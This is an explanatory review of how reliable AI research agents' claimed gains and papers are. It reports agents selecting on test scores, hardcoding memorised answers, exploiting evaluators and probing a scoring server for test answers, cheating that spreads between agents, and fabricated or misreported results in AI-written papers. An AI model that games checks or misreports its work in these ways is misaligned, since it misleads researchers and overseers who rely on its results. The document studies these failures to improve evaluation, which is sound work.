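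The evidence on benchmarks was less clear. Each system had to pick four data sets from a list of 20. Agent Laboratory picked the first four in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly across five levels of difficulty, but when the list included the best existing score on each data set, 47% of its choices came from the easiest level. The system may have been looking for easy tasks, or may have taken a high existing score as a sign of a good benchmark.

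The fourth fault, selecting on test scores, did appear. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects, chosen so that they ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data. They asked each system to pick the best experiment from each project, then reversed only the test scores and asked again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices both times.

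| Experiment's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

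The AI Scientist v2 never picked the worst experiment before the reversal, but picked it about half the time afterwards. The table shows that both systems use the test set as another validation set, but not how much this inflates a typical result, because real validation and test scores seldom disagree as much as they did here.

This experiment gives no evidence of intentional cheating. The developers let the component that picks the winner see the test scores, and a model asked to choose the best experiment uses the numbers it is given. The language models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may choose differently, but they would still see the test scores unless the developers removed them.

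### Selection that nobody intended

Human researchers were selecting on seeds long before agents did. *optimal seeds*, a post on koaning.io, quotes a computer vision study which observed that authors may "inadvertently be searching for a lucky seed" whenever they adjust a model. The main computer vision conferences receive more than 10,000 papers a year, and reviewers then select again among the lucky results.

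A self-improving agent can make the same mistake when it looks for its own weaknesses. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) studies an agent that talks with simulated customers and keeps or reverses updates to itself. The researchers selected tasks the agent had failed and reran them without changing anything. The success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% because some of the failures had been bad luck. On tasks the agent had always solved, the rate fell from 100% to 92.9%.

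An update that did nothing would therefore appear to repair some failures and damage some successes. Comparing new results with the old ones in this way would have reversed 22 of the study's 60 decisions to keep or undo an update. For each of the eight updates that the researchers accepted, the gain on the validation tasks was within 2.1 percentage points of the gain on a separate official benchmark.

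Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much a model can appear to improve itself when it has not changed. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, on its own solutions to maths problems, and ran the same tests on an unchanged copy. With one answer per problem, the unchanged copy appeared to learn six of 200 problems and forget nine. Most of these changes occurred because the server processes many requests together, which slightly alters its arithmetic. When the researchers sent one request at a time, the share of problems whose result changed between two tests fell from 8% to 2%.

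Taking more samples did not fully solve the problem. One published measure counts a problem as newly within reach if the original model fails all 128 attempts and the trained model succeeds at least once. By this measure, the unchanged copy gained 7 of 25 problems. Requiring two successes eliminated the false gains in that comparison, but a single comparison can understate the noise. Across 110 comparisons of the unchanged model with itself, the stricter rule still produced false gains on 5.8% of such problems.

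Changing the seed could also reverse the ranking of two training methods. One method, STaR, trains on the model's solutions that reach the known correct answer. The other trains on solutions that agree with the model's own majority vote, so it needs no answer key. Xu and colleagues counted how many problems each method lost for each one it gained.

| Training method | Problems lost per problem gained, three seeds | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
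|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0.70, 0.74, 0.45 | +5.6 to +6.9 |
| Majority vote | 0.55, 1.53, 1.33 | +4.0, −2.8, −1.0 |

With the first seed, the majority vote did less damage than STaR, but the other two seeds gave the opposite result. A single run could therefore have supported either conclusion, depending on the seed. Training on solutions from a stronger model raised accuracy on competition problems by 13 to 16 points with every seed, so large effects were easy to see. The researchers tested only one small model, and the sizes of the errors will differ elsewhere. But the errors came from ordinary noise and too few repeats, which a more capable model would not remove.

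In practice, intended and unintended selection often occur together. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites earlier experiments with agents on MLE-bench, a collection of machine learning competitions, in which choosing the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. The paper attributes this gap both to agents gaming their self-reported scores and to ordinary reuse of the validation data, but the figure does not separate the two. The gap also overstates the harm they do, because choosing by test score picks up lucky test results as well as better entries.

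### Shortcuts in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) counts how many agents cheat when given the chance. In each of its three tasks, an agent predicts a number or a category from a table of data, and a shortcut raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. In the first task, the training and public test rows come from the same sources, so an agent can look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. In the second, the public test rows are near-copies of training rows. In the third, the labels are chosen by coin flip, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

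Two language models judged about 1,260 runs by seven agents. On average, the two judges classed 57% of the runs as reward hacking, the study's term for a high score that does not reflect the intended goal. The rate was 83% on the shared-source task, 73% on the near-copies and 16% on the coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, at 76%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 21%, partly because many of its runs recorded no experiments.

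The judges were told to also count ordinary optimisation that happened to settle on the shortcut, so 57% is not the rate of deliberate cheating. A standard method that predicts each row from its closest match in the training data would exploit the near-copies automatically, and an agent that tried several standard methods would keep that one because it scored best. Looking up a source's past values is good practice if the model will later make predictions for the same sources. In half of the runs, the agent's instructions did not mention that the result had to work on new sources.

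The agents' own writing gives a better idea of intent. Another model read what the agents had written in the 681 runs that both judges flagged. In 291, the agent identified the shortcut and described it as a successful method. In 113, the agent questioned whether the method was valid but submitted it anyway. Those 113 runs, 9% of all runs, are the clearest evidence of deliberate gaming. Adding the other 291 brings the share to 32%, though some of those agents may not have seen anything wrong with the shortcut.

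In the other half of the runs, the instructions ruled out gains from duplicates and shared sources, but the rate of shortcuts fell only from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4 improved most, from 62% to 38%. Some of the other agents changed their descriptions more than their behaviour. Among matching runs that took a shortcut under both sets of instructions, the share in which the agent openly doubted its method rose from 10% without the rule to 27% with it.

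The count also leaves out some rule-breaking. On the coin-flip task, agents often broke the instructions by using the public test labels to compare models, but the judges did not count this if the submitted program itself was clean. Because the 57% includes accidents and omits some deliberate violations, it is most useful as the share of reported gains that would fail on new data when an easy shortcut exists.

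Agents do not always have such shortcuts. Before building BaitBench, Prasad and colleagues ran the original autoresearch loop with five agents and saw no cheating, even when the targets were impossible, but they did only a few runs.

The Quran project in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* showed a stronger sign of intent. The agents' programs had to identify which verses a person had recited, and the scoring script printed the correct verse numbers after each mistake. In all three of its runs, OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.5, wrote answers for particular recordings into its program. The three programs contained between 19 and 41 verse numbers each, and one entry matched a single garbled transcript. Claude Code, using Opus 4.8, did not do this in any of its three runs, and it stopped much earlier.

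Nobody writes such an entry by accident, so this was deliberate fitting to the test data. The instructions asked for a lower error and did not forbid memorising. The researchers then added a hidden test set, told the agents about it, stopped printing the answers and isolated the runs from one another. After these changes, Codex no longer memorised, and its programs had a lower average error than Claude's on new recordings, excluding one failure to reject speech that was not a recitation. The first experiment would have been a poor guide to which agent had the better method.

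*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) provides the best evidence that ordinary searches can avoid these problems. A Claude Opus agent searched for good models on eight data sets and received only scores from the validation data. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in at most 32 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The second agent largely matched the first agent's result. So little information fits into 32 tokens that the strategy could hardly have depended on quirks of the validation examples.

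The researchers also deliberately induced overfitting by giving agents direct access to the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of the 102 points where the agents set a new record, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. The experiment changed both the access and the instructions, so it can't show which mattered more. The searches without these changes used validation sets of at least 5,000 examples, which leave much less room for luck than the handful of questions in some self-improvement loops.

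### How cheating spreads between agents

Research agents increasingly work in groups and build on one another's results. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether cheating spreads through such groups, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one incorrect visible test. Correct code would fail that test, so an agent could pass it only by tailoring its code to the test, which the instructions prohibited.

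Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The intent is clearer here than in BaitBench, because the rule was explicit and the cheat had no legitimate use.

Rejecting cheats only partly deterred other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as permission. Agents can also see from the record that the method passes, which would explain why they copy even rejected cheats. Warnings worked well if they came before acceptance. When agents saw one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning from an honest agent reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2.

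Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on the next problem in the same conversation (70%, against 32% of the others). The difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In networks of 256 agents, where nobody marked any work as accepted, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

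These rates do not transfer directly to machine learning research. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, whereas a research agent can usually find some real improvement. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The agents in Arcadia's third run could read one another's entries and all eventually resubmitted, which is consistent with copying, but each could also have noticed the noise for itself. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a closer case, in which one of a group of agents working on mathematical proofs found a weakness in the automatic checker and others picked up the trick from a shared library.

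Most of Vaid's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, which is no longer OpenAI's newest model. The exception to the pattern was Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's current generation, which saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. But Vaid tested no other Claude model, and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In the Quran project, by contrast, GPT-5.5 memorised answers and Opus 4.8 did not. A model's good behaviour on one task is therefore a poor reason to trust its scores on another.

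## Do agents' gains hold on new data and larger models?

A method that scores well because of a lucky seed or a memorised answer works only where the agent scored it. The strictest test of a gain is therefore to apply the finished method to a new data set or a larger model and retrain. The agents' gains on AGENT4SCI held on hidden data, but that data came from the same benchmarks. A real gain can also fail the strictest test, because some improvements suit only one model or one kind of data.

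### Nine agents and a weak teacher

Two studies from Anthropic apply this test to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. One concerns how people could supervise AI systems if those systems become more capable than they are. Researchers imitate this situation by having a small, weak model label the training examples for a stronger one. Some labels are wrong, and the aim is to train the strong model to outperform the weak one.

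Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher had half a billion weights and the student four billion. On the main data set, the student had to predict which chatbot replies people prefer. Let $w$ be the teacher's accuracy, $c$ the accuracy of a student trained on correct labels, and $a$ the accuracy of a student trained with the method under test. The method's "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is

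$$\frac{a-w}{c-w}.$$

In an invented example, if the teacher gets 60%, the correctly taught student 80% and the new student 75%, the PGR is 0.75. Dividing by the 20-point gap between the teacher and the correctly taught student also magnifies noise, so one percentage point of accuracy gained by luck adds 0.05 to the PGR.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours that cost about $18,000. Each agent started from a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data, and could read the others' findings and code. A team of agents without these suggestions still reached almost three times the human score.

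The agents could check their predictions against the test data behind the 0.97 as often as they liked. They sent the predictions to a server that returned the PGR, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned the test set into a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the best-scoring one to train the next generation, and repeated the process. Agents also worked out the answers to individual test questions by changing one prediction and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, says that the researchers disqualified the hacks they detected. But a model picked for its lucky seed looks much like any other, so the 0.97 is probably still somewhat inflated.

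### Did the human baseline have an equal budget?

Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. The human and agent budgets were closer in money terms. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic's later study paid human researchers, 112 hours would cost $16,800, before any computing costs.

The humans and the agents also had different tasks. The humans tuned four methods that other people had invented, while the agents could invent new ones and start from the humans' working code. Wen and colleagues write that the agents "outperform human researchers", but their experiment compares new methods with tuned old ones. They did not ask any human to spend the week inventing a method.

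Some of the agents' methods also used more computing power. One that scored 0.93 trained 16 models and averaged their predictions, so a fair comparison would have to use the same averaging with the older methods. That might narrow the gap a little, but averaging and a few more weeks of tuning seem very unlikely to lift the older methods from 0.23 to anywhere near 0.97.

### Two new tasks and a production model

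Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' ideas on tasks that had not been used to develop them. The student had to judge whether computer programs and answers to maths problems were correct. Under the researchers' own rules, they could retune hyperparameters but not change the methods.

The idea that had scored 0.97 reached 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, and the code score was still about double the best human-tuned result. The other idea reached 0.75 on maths but made the student worse on code. It relied on guesses the strong model made before training, which were much poorer for code.

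A lucky seed on chat data doesn't improve results on maths, so luck can't explain most of the best idea's gain. But the researchers tested only two ideas, both of which had already done well, so there is little evidence on how often such ideas transfer.

The final trial used Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system and a data set about helpfulness. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise floor. Anthropic's summary says the trial tested the agents' most effective method, but the full account by Wen and colleagues says it tested a different one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method with a PGR of 0.97 would work at that scale.

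The method failed for much the same reason as the idea that did not transfer to code. It starts from the strong model's untrained preferences, which were too weak on the production data to correct the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues had asked the model for only a single letter, A or B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have produced a stronger signal. They also conclude that their agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to find them.

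### Ten alignment failures

The later study gave agents a broader target. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten faults out of small language models. The faults included deception, flattering the user, and obeying instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection). For each fault, the agents tried to raise the scores on three to five benchmarks at once. On each benchmark, the study measured the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed,

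$$\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{1-\text{baseline}},$$

where the baseline was the untrained model's score. The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. They never saw the benchmark questions, and they submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could not extract answers one at a time.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the top method on the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents hadn't been told about. Some of these benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. The power-seeking benchmark used unseen games from the same collection, while the prompt injection benchmark switched from plain text to an agent using tools.

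Chen, Wen and Kirchner also retrained methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. These models were still fairly small, with at most about 33 billion weights. The researchers chose a method for this test by comparing the leading candidates on the held-out benchmark, which made the benchmark a validation set. They therefore added an audit that they did not use to make any choices, in which another model invents conversations to provoke the fault. The agents' methods beat the untrained model in almost every audit.

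These methods transferred much more consistently than the two weak-to-strong ideas, and the breadth of the target was probably a large part of the reason. When a team working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on one unseen benchmark, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on another. Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, which measures whether a model can be tricked into helping with harmful requests. All three raised their scores on their own benchmark, but their winning methods made almost no difference on average on other benchmarks. The usual kind of hidden test set, made of new questions from the same benchmark, would probably have confirmed these gains without revealing how narrow they were.

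Even with several benchmarks, the final gains on the leaderboard added little. For two faults, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard. The audit rates harm from 1 (safest) to 10.

| Position on the agents' leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
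| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On deception, the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the ranking, and the difference between them was well within the margin of error. Selection on noise would produce this result, but there may also have been nothing more to learn from the benchmarks, or the small models may have been about as safe as they could get. Four methods per fault are too few to tell. Agents sometimes reran the same model in the hope of a better score, but this had little effect. The researchers flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, 26 of them for such reruns, and only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

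The winning methods probably also made the models worse at following instructions. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but this check could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points. The score for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop is within its own margin of error, but the ten methods cover five different models, and if each model had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all five would have got worse only about one time in 32.

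For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours per idea, and the study team trained and scored each one with three seeds. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults. On three of those faults, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

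The humans never saw a score and could not revise their ideas, which is a severe handicap when a method scores zero if it fails on a single benchmark. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, compared with about four human ideas per fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner recognise both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

Teams of agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. At an even pace over the 48 hours allowed, a team would have tried about 20 methods by then. This suggests that the agents won mainly by trying many methods and using the feedback, and that their first ideas were no better than the best human one.

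### From 12 layers to 24

Karpathy tested whether autoresearch findings transfer to a larger model in nanochat, his project for training a small chatbot cheaply. An agent ran about 700 experiments over two days on a 12-layer model and found around 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model and measured how long it had to train to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the changes "easily translated", and the training time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

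This result is stronger than most because Karpathy repeated the runs. The target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565, averaged over 22 tests. Seven runs of the previous version averaged 0.2571, with a standard deviation of about 0.005. Five runs of the new version averaged 0.2690, even though each trained on about 8% less text. The difference is nearly four standard errors, so luck is very unlikely to explain it.

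The test does not show which of the changes carried over to the larger model, because Karpathy applied them all together. A few strong changes could hide several useless ones. The larger model also used the same code and the same kind of training text, so the test covered scale but not new data.

Karpathy reported on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that the time had fallen again, from 1.80 hours to 1.65. He had told the agent to look for ideas in the code from the nanoGPT speedrun. This round included changes to the model's structure as well as tuning.

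Some settings do not carry over to larger models. The project's original batch size of about half a million tokens suited the 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Karpathy replaced the fixed number with a formula that sets the batch size based on the model's depth. He also requires any change submitted to the leaderboard to work across a range of model sizes.

### Longer training and other models

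A short experiment can also favour methods that learn quickly at first and then stall. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a version of autoresearch in which agents pursued nine goals, such as reaching a set score with as little training text as possible. Each candidate trained for ten minutes. The researchers then trained six of the resulting programs, and the agents' starting program, for an hour.

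After 30 minutes, all six of the agents' programs were well ahead of the starting program, having reached their scores with 28% to 43% less time, text or updates than it needed. After 60 minutes, all six were behind, scoring between 0.9365 and 0.9765 bits per byte against the starting program's 0.9295 (lower is better). Even the smallest of these gaps is seven times the seed noise that Gao and colleagues measured on a similar task.

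*Auto-Research Arena* describes this as transfer "far beyond the search horizon", and the advantage did last four to five times as long as the original runs. At least two of the programs fell behind at the end because their learning rates had dropped to zero or nearly zero within half an hour. Anyone planning an hour of training would stretch that schedule, so the agents' other ideas may still be good. But someone who picked a program by its ten-minute score and ran it unchanged for an hour would have done better with the original program.

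The researchers also gave an agent a library of ideas from all the searches and let it design a program for one hour of training. The program scored 0.9112, clearly better than the starting program at the same model size. The comparison can't show how much the library helped, because a new one-hour search might have found a similar improvement without it.

Agents can also improve their own software, and those gains may depend on the language model that runs it. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested an agent's program before and after the agent made a long series of improvements to it, all selected using Gemini 3 Flash. The improved program also raised the average scores of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, on two benchmarks, but Fable 5's gain on machine learning competitions was within one standard error. A program that compensates for a weaker model's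 mistakes may be less helpful to a model that makes fewer of them.

### When is a narrow gain worth having?

In the Hacker News discussion, user rfw300 asked Karpathy whether his agent had found broadly useful ideas or "just industrialized overfitting" to one combination of model, data and hardware. Another user, whiplash451, asked why autoresearch should have to generalise better than human research does.

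It is fair to compare agents with humans, because human ideas often fail to transfer too, as Narang and colleagues found with changes to the Transformer. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined 77 records in the nanoGPT speedrun. Its example of a breakthrough is Muon, an optimiser that developers later used in very large models such as Kimi K2. It judged the four records credited to AI agents by April 2026 to be shallow or moderate, but not very different from recent human ones. The comparison avoids a double standard, but it does not show that a particular gain is real, since human researchers have published many false ones.

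People use "overfitting" to describe two different problems. A method may fit the particular validation examples, which makes its gain false. It may instead fit a particular model, data source and machine, in which case the gain is real, but only for people who use that combination. In the speedrun, an AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that humans had missed for months. The fix was useful only in that program, but people wouldn't call it overfitting.

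Cheap agents make narrow gains more valuable, because people can repeat the search for each new model instead of relying on transfer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work directly on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The search maximised this same score, so the 65% probably somewhat overstates how aligned the early version was.

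Repeating the search is impractical when each experiment costs too much. A company can't train its largest model hundreds of times to find the best settings, so it has to search on small models and hope that the results carry over. A gain that exists only on the small model has no value to that company, even if it holds across many seeds.

Running the search again is also impossible when nobody can measure success on the final task. The agents in the weak-to-strong study could improve their methods because the researchers had the correct labels and could calculate the PGR. People supervising an AI system more capable than themselves would not have those labels, so they would need a method that already works on unfamiliar models and tasks.

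Even success on new data can be misleading. On the maths task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and ignored the teacher. Wen and colleagues found that high-scoring tricks of this kind also worked on their harder test problems, because those problems had the same pattern. Such a trick might be useful for marking maths answers, but it would not help with learning from a weak teacher.

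## How reliable are the papers that AI systems write?

Two large audits in 2026 examined a total of 252 AI-written papers, and none met the auditors' standard. The papers described experiments that the agents had not run as stated, or gave numbers that disagreed with the agents' own files. Most of the faults had little to do with baselines, but they matter to anyone judging a claimed gain, because a reader who has only the paper must assume that the comparison in it took place.

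### Early systems and their corrections

In 2024 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the original AI Scientist, which writes papers and reviews them. *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 independent evaluation by Beel and colleagues that found invented numbers in the original system's papers, and experiments that did not support the stated conclusions.

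The second version of The AI Scientist wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first accepted workshop paper written entirely by an AI system. But researchers had first picked three promising ideas from 40 that the system proposed, according to *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026). One paper accepted after such a selection is weak evidence about the system's typical output.

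Sakana had to correct another claim in 2025. It had publicly announced large speed-ups from its AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes low-level code for graphics processors. Outsiders then found that the agent's programs had exploited a flaw in the evaluation, which nobody at Sakana had caught before the announcement, and the company revised the results. This was the same kind of evaluation gaming already seen in hill-climbing agents.

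Both of these corrections concern a single company, but the problem appears to be general. MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark in which coding agents carried out open-ended machine learning projects, found fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

### A search that stops when it wins

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, gave their system the easier job of improving on the method of one published paper, starting from that paper and its code. The three starting papers covered two topics: recognising images that belong to none of the known categories, and detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data.

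The system first gets a working version of its idea, then has up to 50 attempts to improve it. It stops as soon as one attempt beats the baseline. This rule almost guarantees a positive result. Suppose none of the 50 versions is really better and every score is equally noisy. The search fails only if the baseline has the highest of the 51 scores, so it reports an improvement with probability 50/51, or 98%. Two of the three starting methods involve no training, so random seeds would add little noise to their scores, and a lucky version would be one that happens to suit the evaluation data.

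Miyai and colleagues concede the point. The gains were small, they write, and some of the solutions "may have been discovered only by chance".

The system produced 18 papers, six from each starting paper. A team member who knew the subject picked the best of each six. DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, gave the three chosen papers an average score of 5.75 out of 10 and all 18 an average of 5.30. Its averages for the published papers of five earlier systems ranged from 2.75 to 4.50. This comparison favours the new system in one respect, because its writing stage had already revised each paper three times using feedback from other AI reviewers.

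The scores were also a poor guide to how much of a paper was invented. For one of the starting papers, the system wrote versions that scored 6.25 and 6.50, but the team found more invented numbers and claims in them than in the version it had chosen, which scored 6.

Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems are the main authors and also review the submissions. The conference rejected the papers, and the reviewers criticized them for small improvements and for comparing only with the starting method. Miyai and colleagues agreed, and said that such systems still could not choose other methods to compare with and reproduce them accurately. Many of the human papers that failed on re-testing had the same weakness, a small gain over a single baseline.

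### One paper from four attempts

The same conference accepted a paper from Trehan and Chopra. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to plan research projects and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry them out. They tried four ideas, and three of the attempts failed.

In one attempt, the agent was supposed to combine a learned simulation of an environment with a new way of planning inside it. Training hit a time limit after 1% of the steps. The agent then swapped the planner for a simpler standard method, which removed the idea the experiment was meant to test. The attempt also used only one seed. In another case, an agent ran its tests even though its baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. Almost any working method would beat a baseline that bad, so the result could not have shown that the new idea helped.

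The successful attempt produced a negative result, showing that one way of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot fails. Three AI reviewers and one human reviewer recommended accepting the paper, mostly as a borderline case. It also passed a code audit by the organisers, who accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. But people had done important work on the paper, noticing faulty output that the agents had missed and editing the text twice, the second time to tone down its claims.

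Four attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate, since one success in four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. They are more useful for showing how a project goes wrong. An agent can replace the method without saying so and still produce a complete paper with a comparison that looks valid.

### The same papers with and without their files

Zhang and colleagues collected enough papers to count such failures. In their project, ResearchArena, three agents each wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, for a total of 117 papers. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent received a subject area and short guidelines, then chose its own research question.

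The team assessed every paper in three ways. First, an automatic reviewer from Stanford read only the manuscript. Next, all three agents reviewed each paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two members of the team inspected each paper and its files by hand, mainly to check whether the paper described the work truthfully.

| Agent | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Paper disagrees with files | Underpowered | Departs from plan |
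|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% | 18% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% | 21% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% | 33% |

Language models gave the scores in the first two columns, and people judged the other three. When reviewers saw only the manuscripts, Claude Code scored half a point higher than Codex and slightly higher than the average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. When they could also see the files, its lead over Codex shrank to less than a tenth of a point. The people who inspected the work found mismatches between the papers and their files six times as often for Claude Code as for Codex.

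Access to the files probably explains part of the drop in scores, but the experiment can't show how much. The two kinds of review used different reviewers, and the second group may have been harsher. The agents also reviewed their own papers along with the others. Nobody scored human papers together with their code, so it is unclear how much a typical conference paper's score would have dropped under the same kind of review.

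The manuscript-only reviewer was weak by another measure too. Zhang and colleagues gave it 100 papers that ICLR had accepted and 100 that it had rejected. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher on average, compared with a gap of 1.52 points in the scores of the conference's human reviewers. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because their scores had helped decide which papers were accepted. Still, the manuscript-only reviewer barely distinguished accepted from rejected papers, so its scores can't show that an agent's paper is as good as a human one.

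The agents failed in different ways. Kimi Code invented results and reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code sometimes made up results when an experiment failed. Codex was mostly truthful but tried little, and often described its work as a pilot study. In the table, "underpowered" covers papers that used one small data set where a reader would expect several, only one model size, or one random seed where the result depends on chance. A careful reader could spot many of these faults from the paper alone, but couldn't tell an invented baseline from a real one.

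All three agents also tended to compare their methods with old baselines, even when their own papers discussed newer ones. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often this happened. More computing power did not help Codex. When it repeated the eight most demanding subject areas on eight newer graphics processors instead of one, its average score with code and logs fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

A smaller study gives a better impression of agents' honesty. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents work on the questions behind two unpublished human papers. The researchers read all the code and the raw records of the language models' output, and found no significant gaming. The agents began with more appealing claims but dropped them and reported negative results. In five cases a subordinate agent misreported a result, but the agent in charge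 had instructions to check its work and caught all five. The people who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers because the agents had made little scientific progress. With only two papers, the study shows that agents can report truthfully, but not how often they do.

### 135 attempts at problems set by scientists

An agent that chooses its own question may write a bad paper because the question was bad. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using 15 problems from ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories. Each problem was a way to extend the scientist's own published or forthcoming work, and the fields were quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and machine learning for science. Each scientist also set out the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet.

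Nine agents attempted all 15 problems. They received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of conditions, and they had no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the system restarted it up to five times.

None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check, which tests whether a paper truthfully describes the work behind it. Only three agents passed that check on any paper: GPT-6 Astra on 11 of 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The table shows these three separately from the other six.

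| Integrity failure | All agents (135 papers) | Best three (45) | Other six (90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match the code | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Numbers contradict the record | 85 | 8 | 77 |
| Claimed work was never done | 68 | 7 | 61 |
| Held-out data used in development | 23 | 5 | 18 |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| Baseline results misreported | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Fixed values presented as computed results | 2 | 0 | 2 |
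| **Papers failing the check** | **114** | **24** | **90** |

A paper can fail in several ways, so the rows add up to more than the totals. The gap between the two groups is large, and each company's newer models did better than its older ones. The number of papers that passed the check was zero for Claude Opus 5, four for Opus 5.5, six for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The 84% failure rate across all nine agents is therefore a bad estimate for the best agent, which failed 27% of the time.

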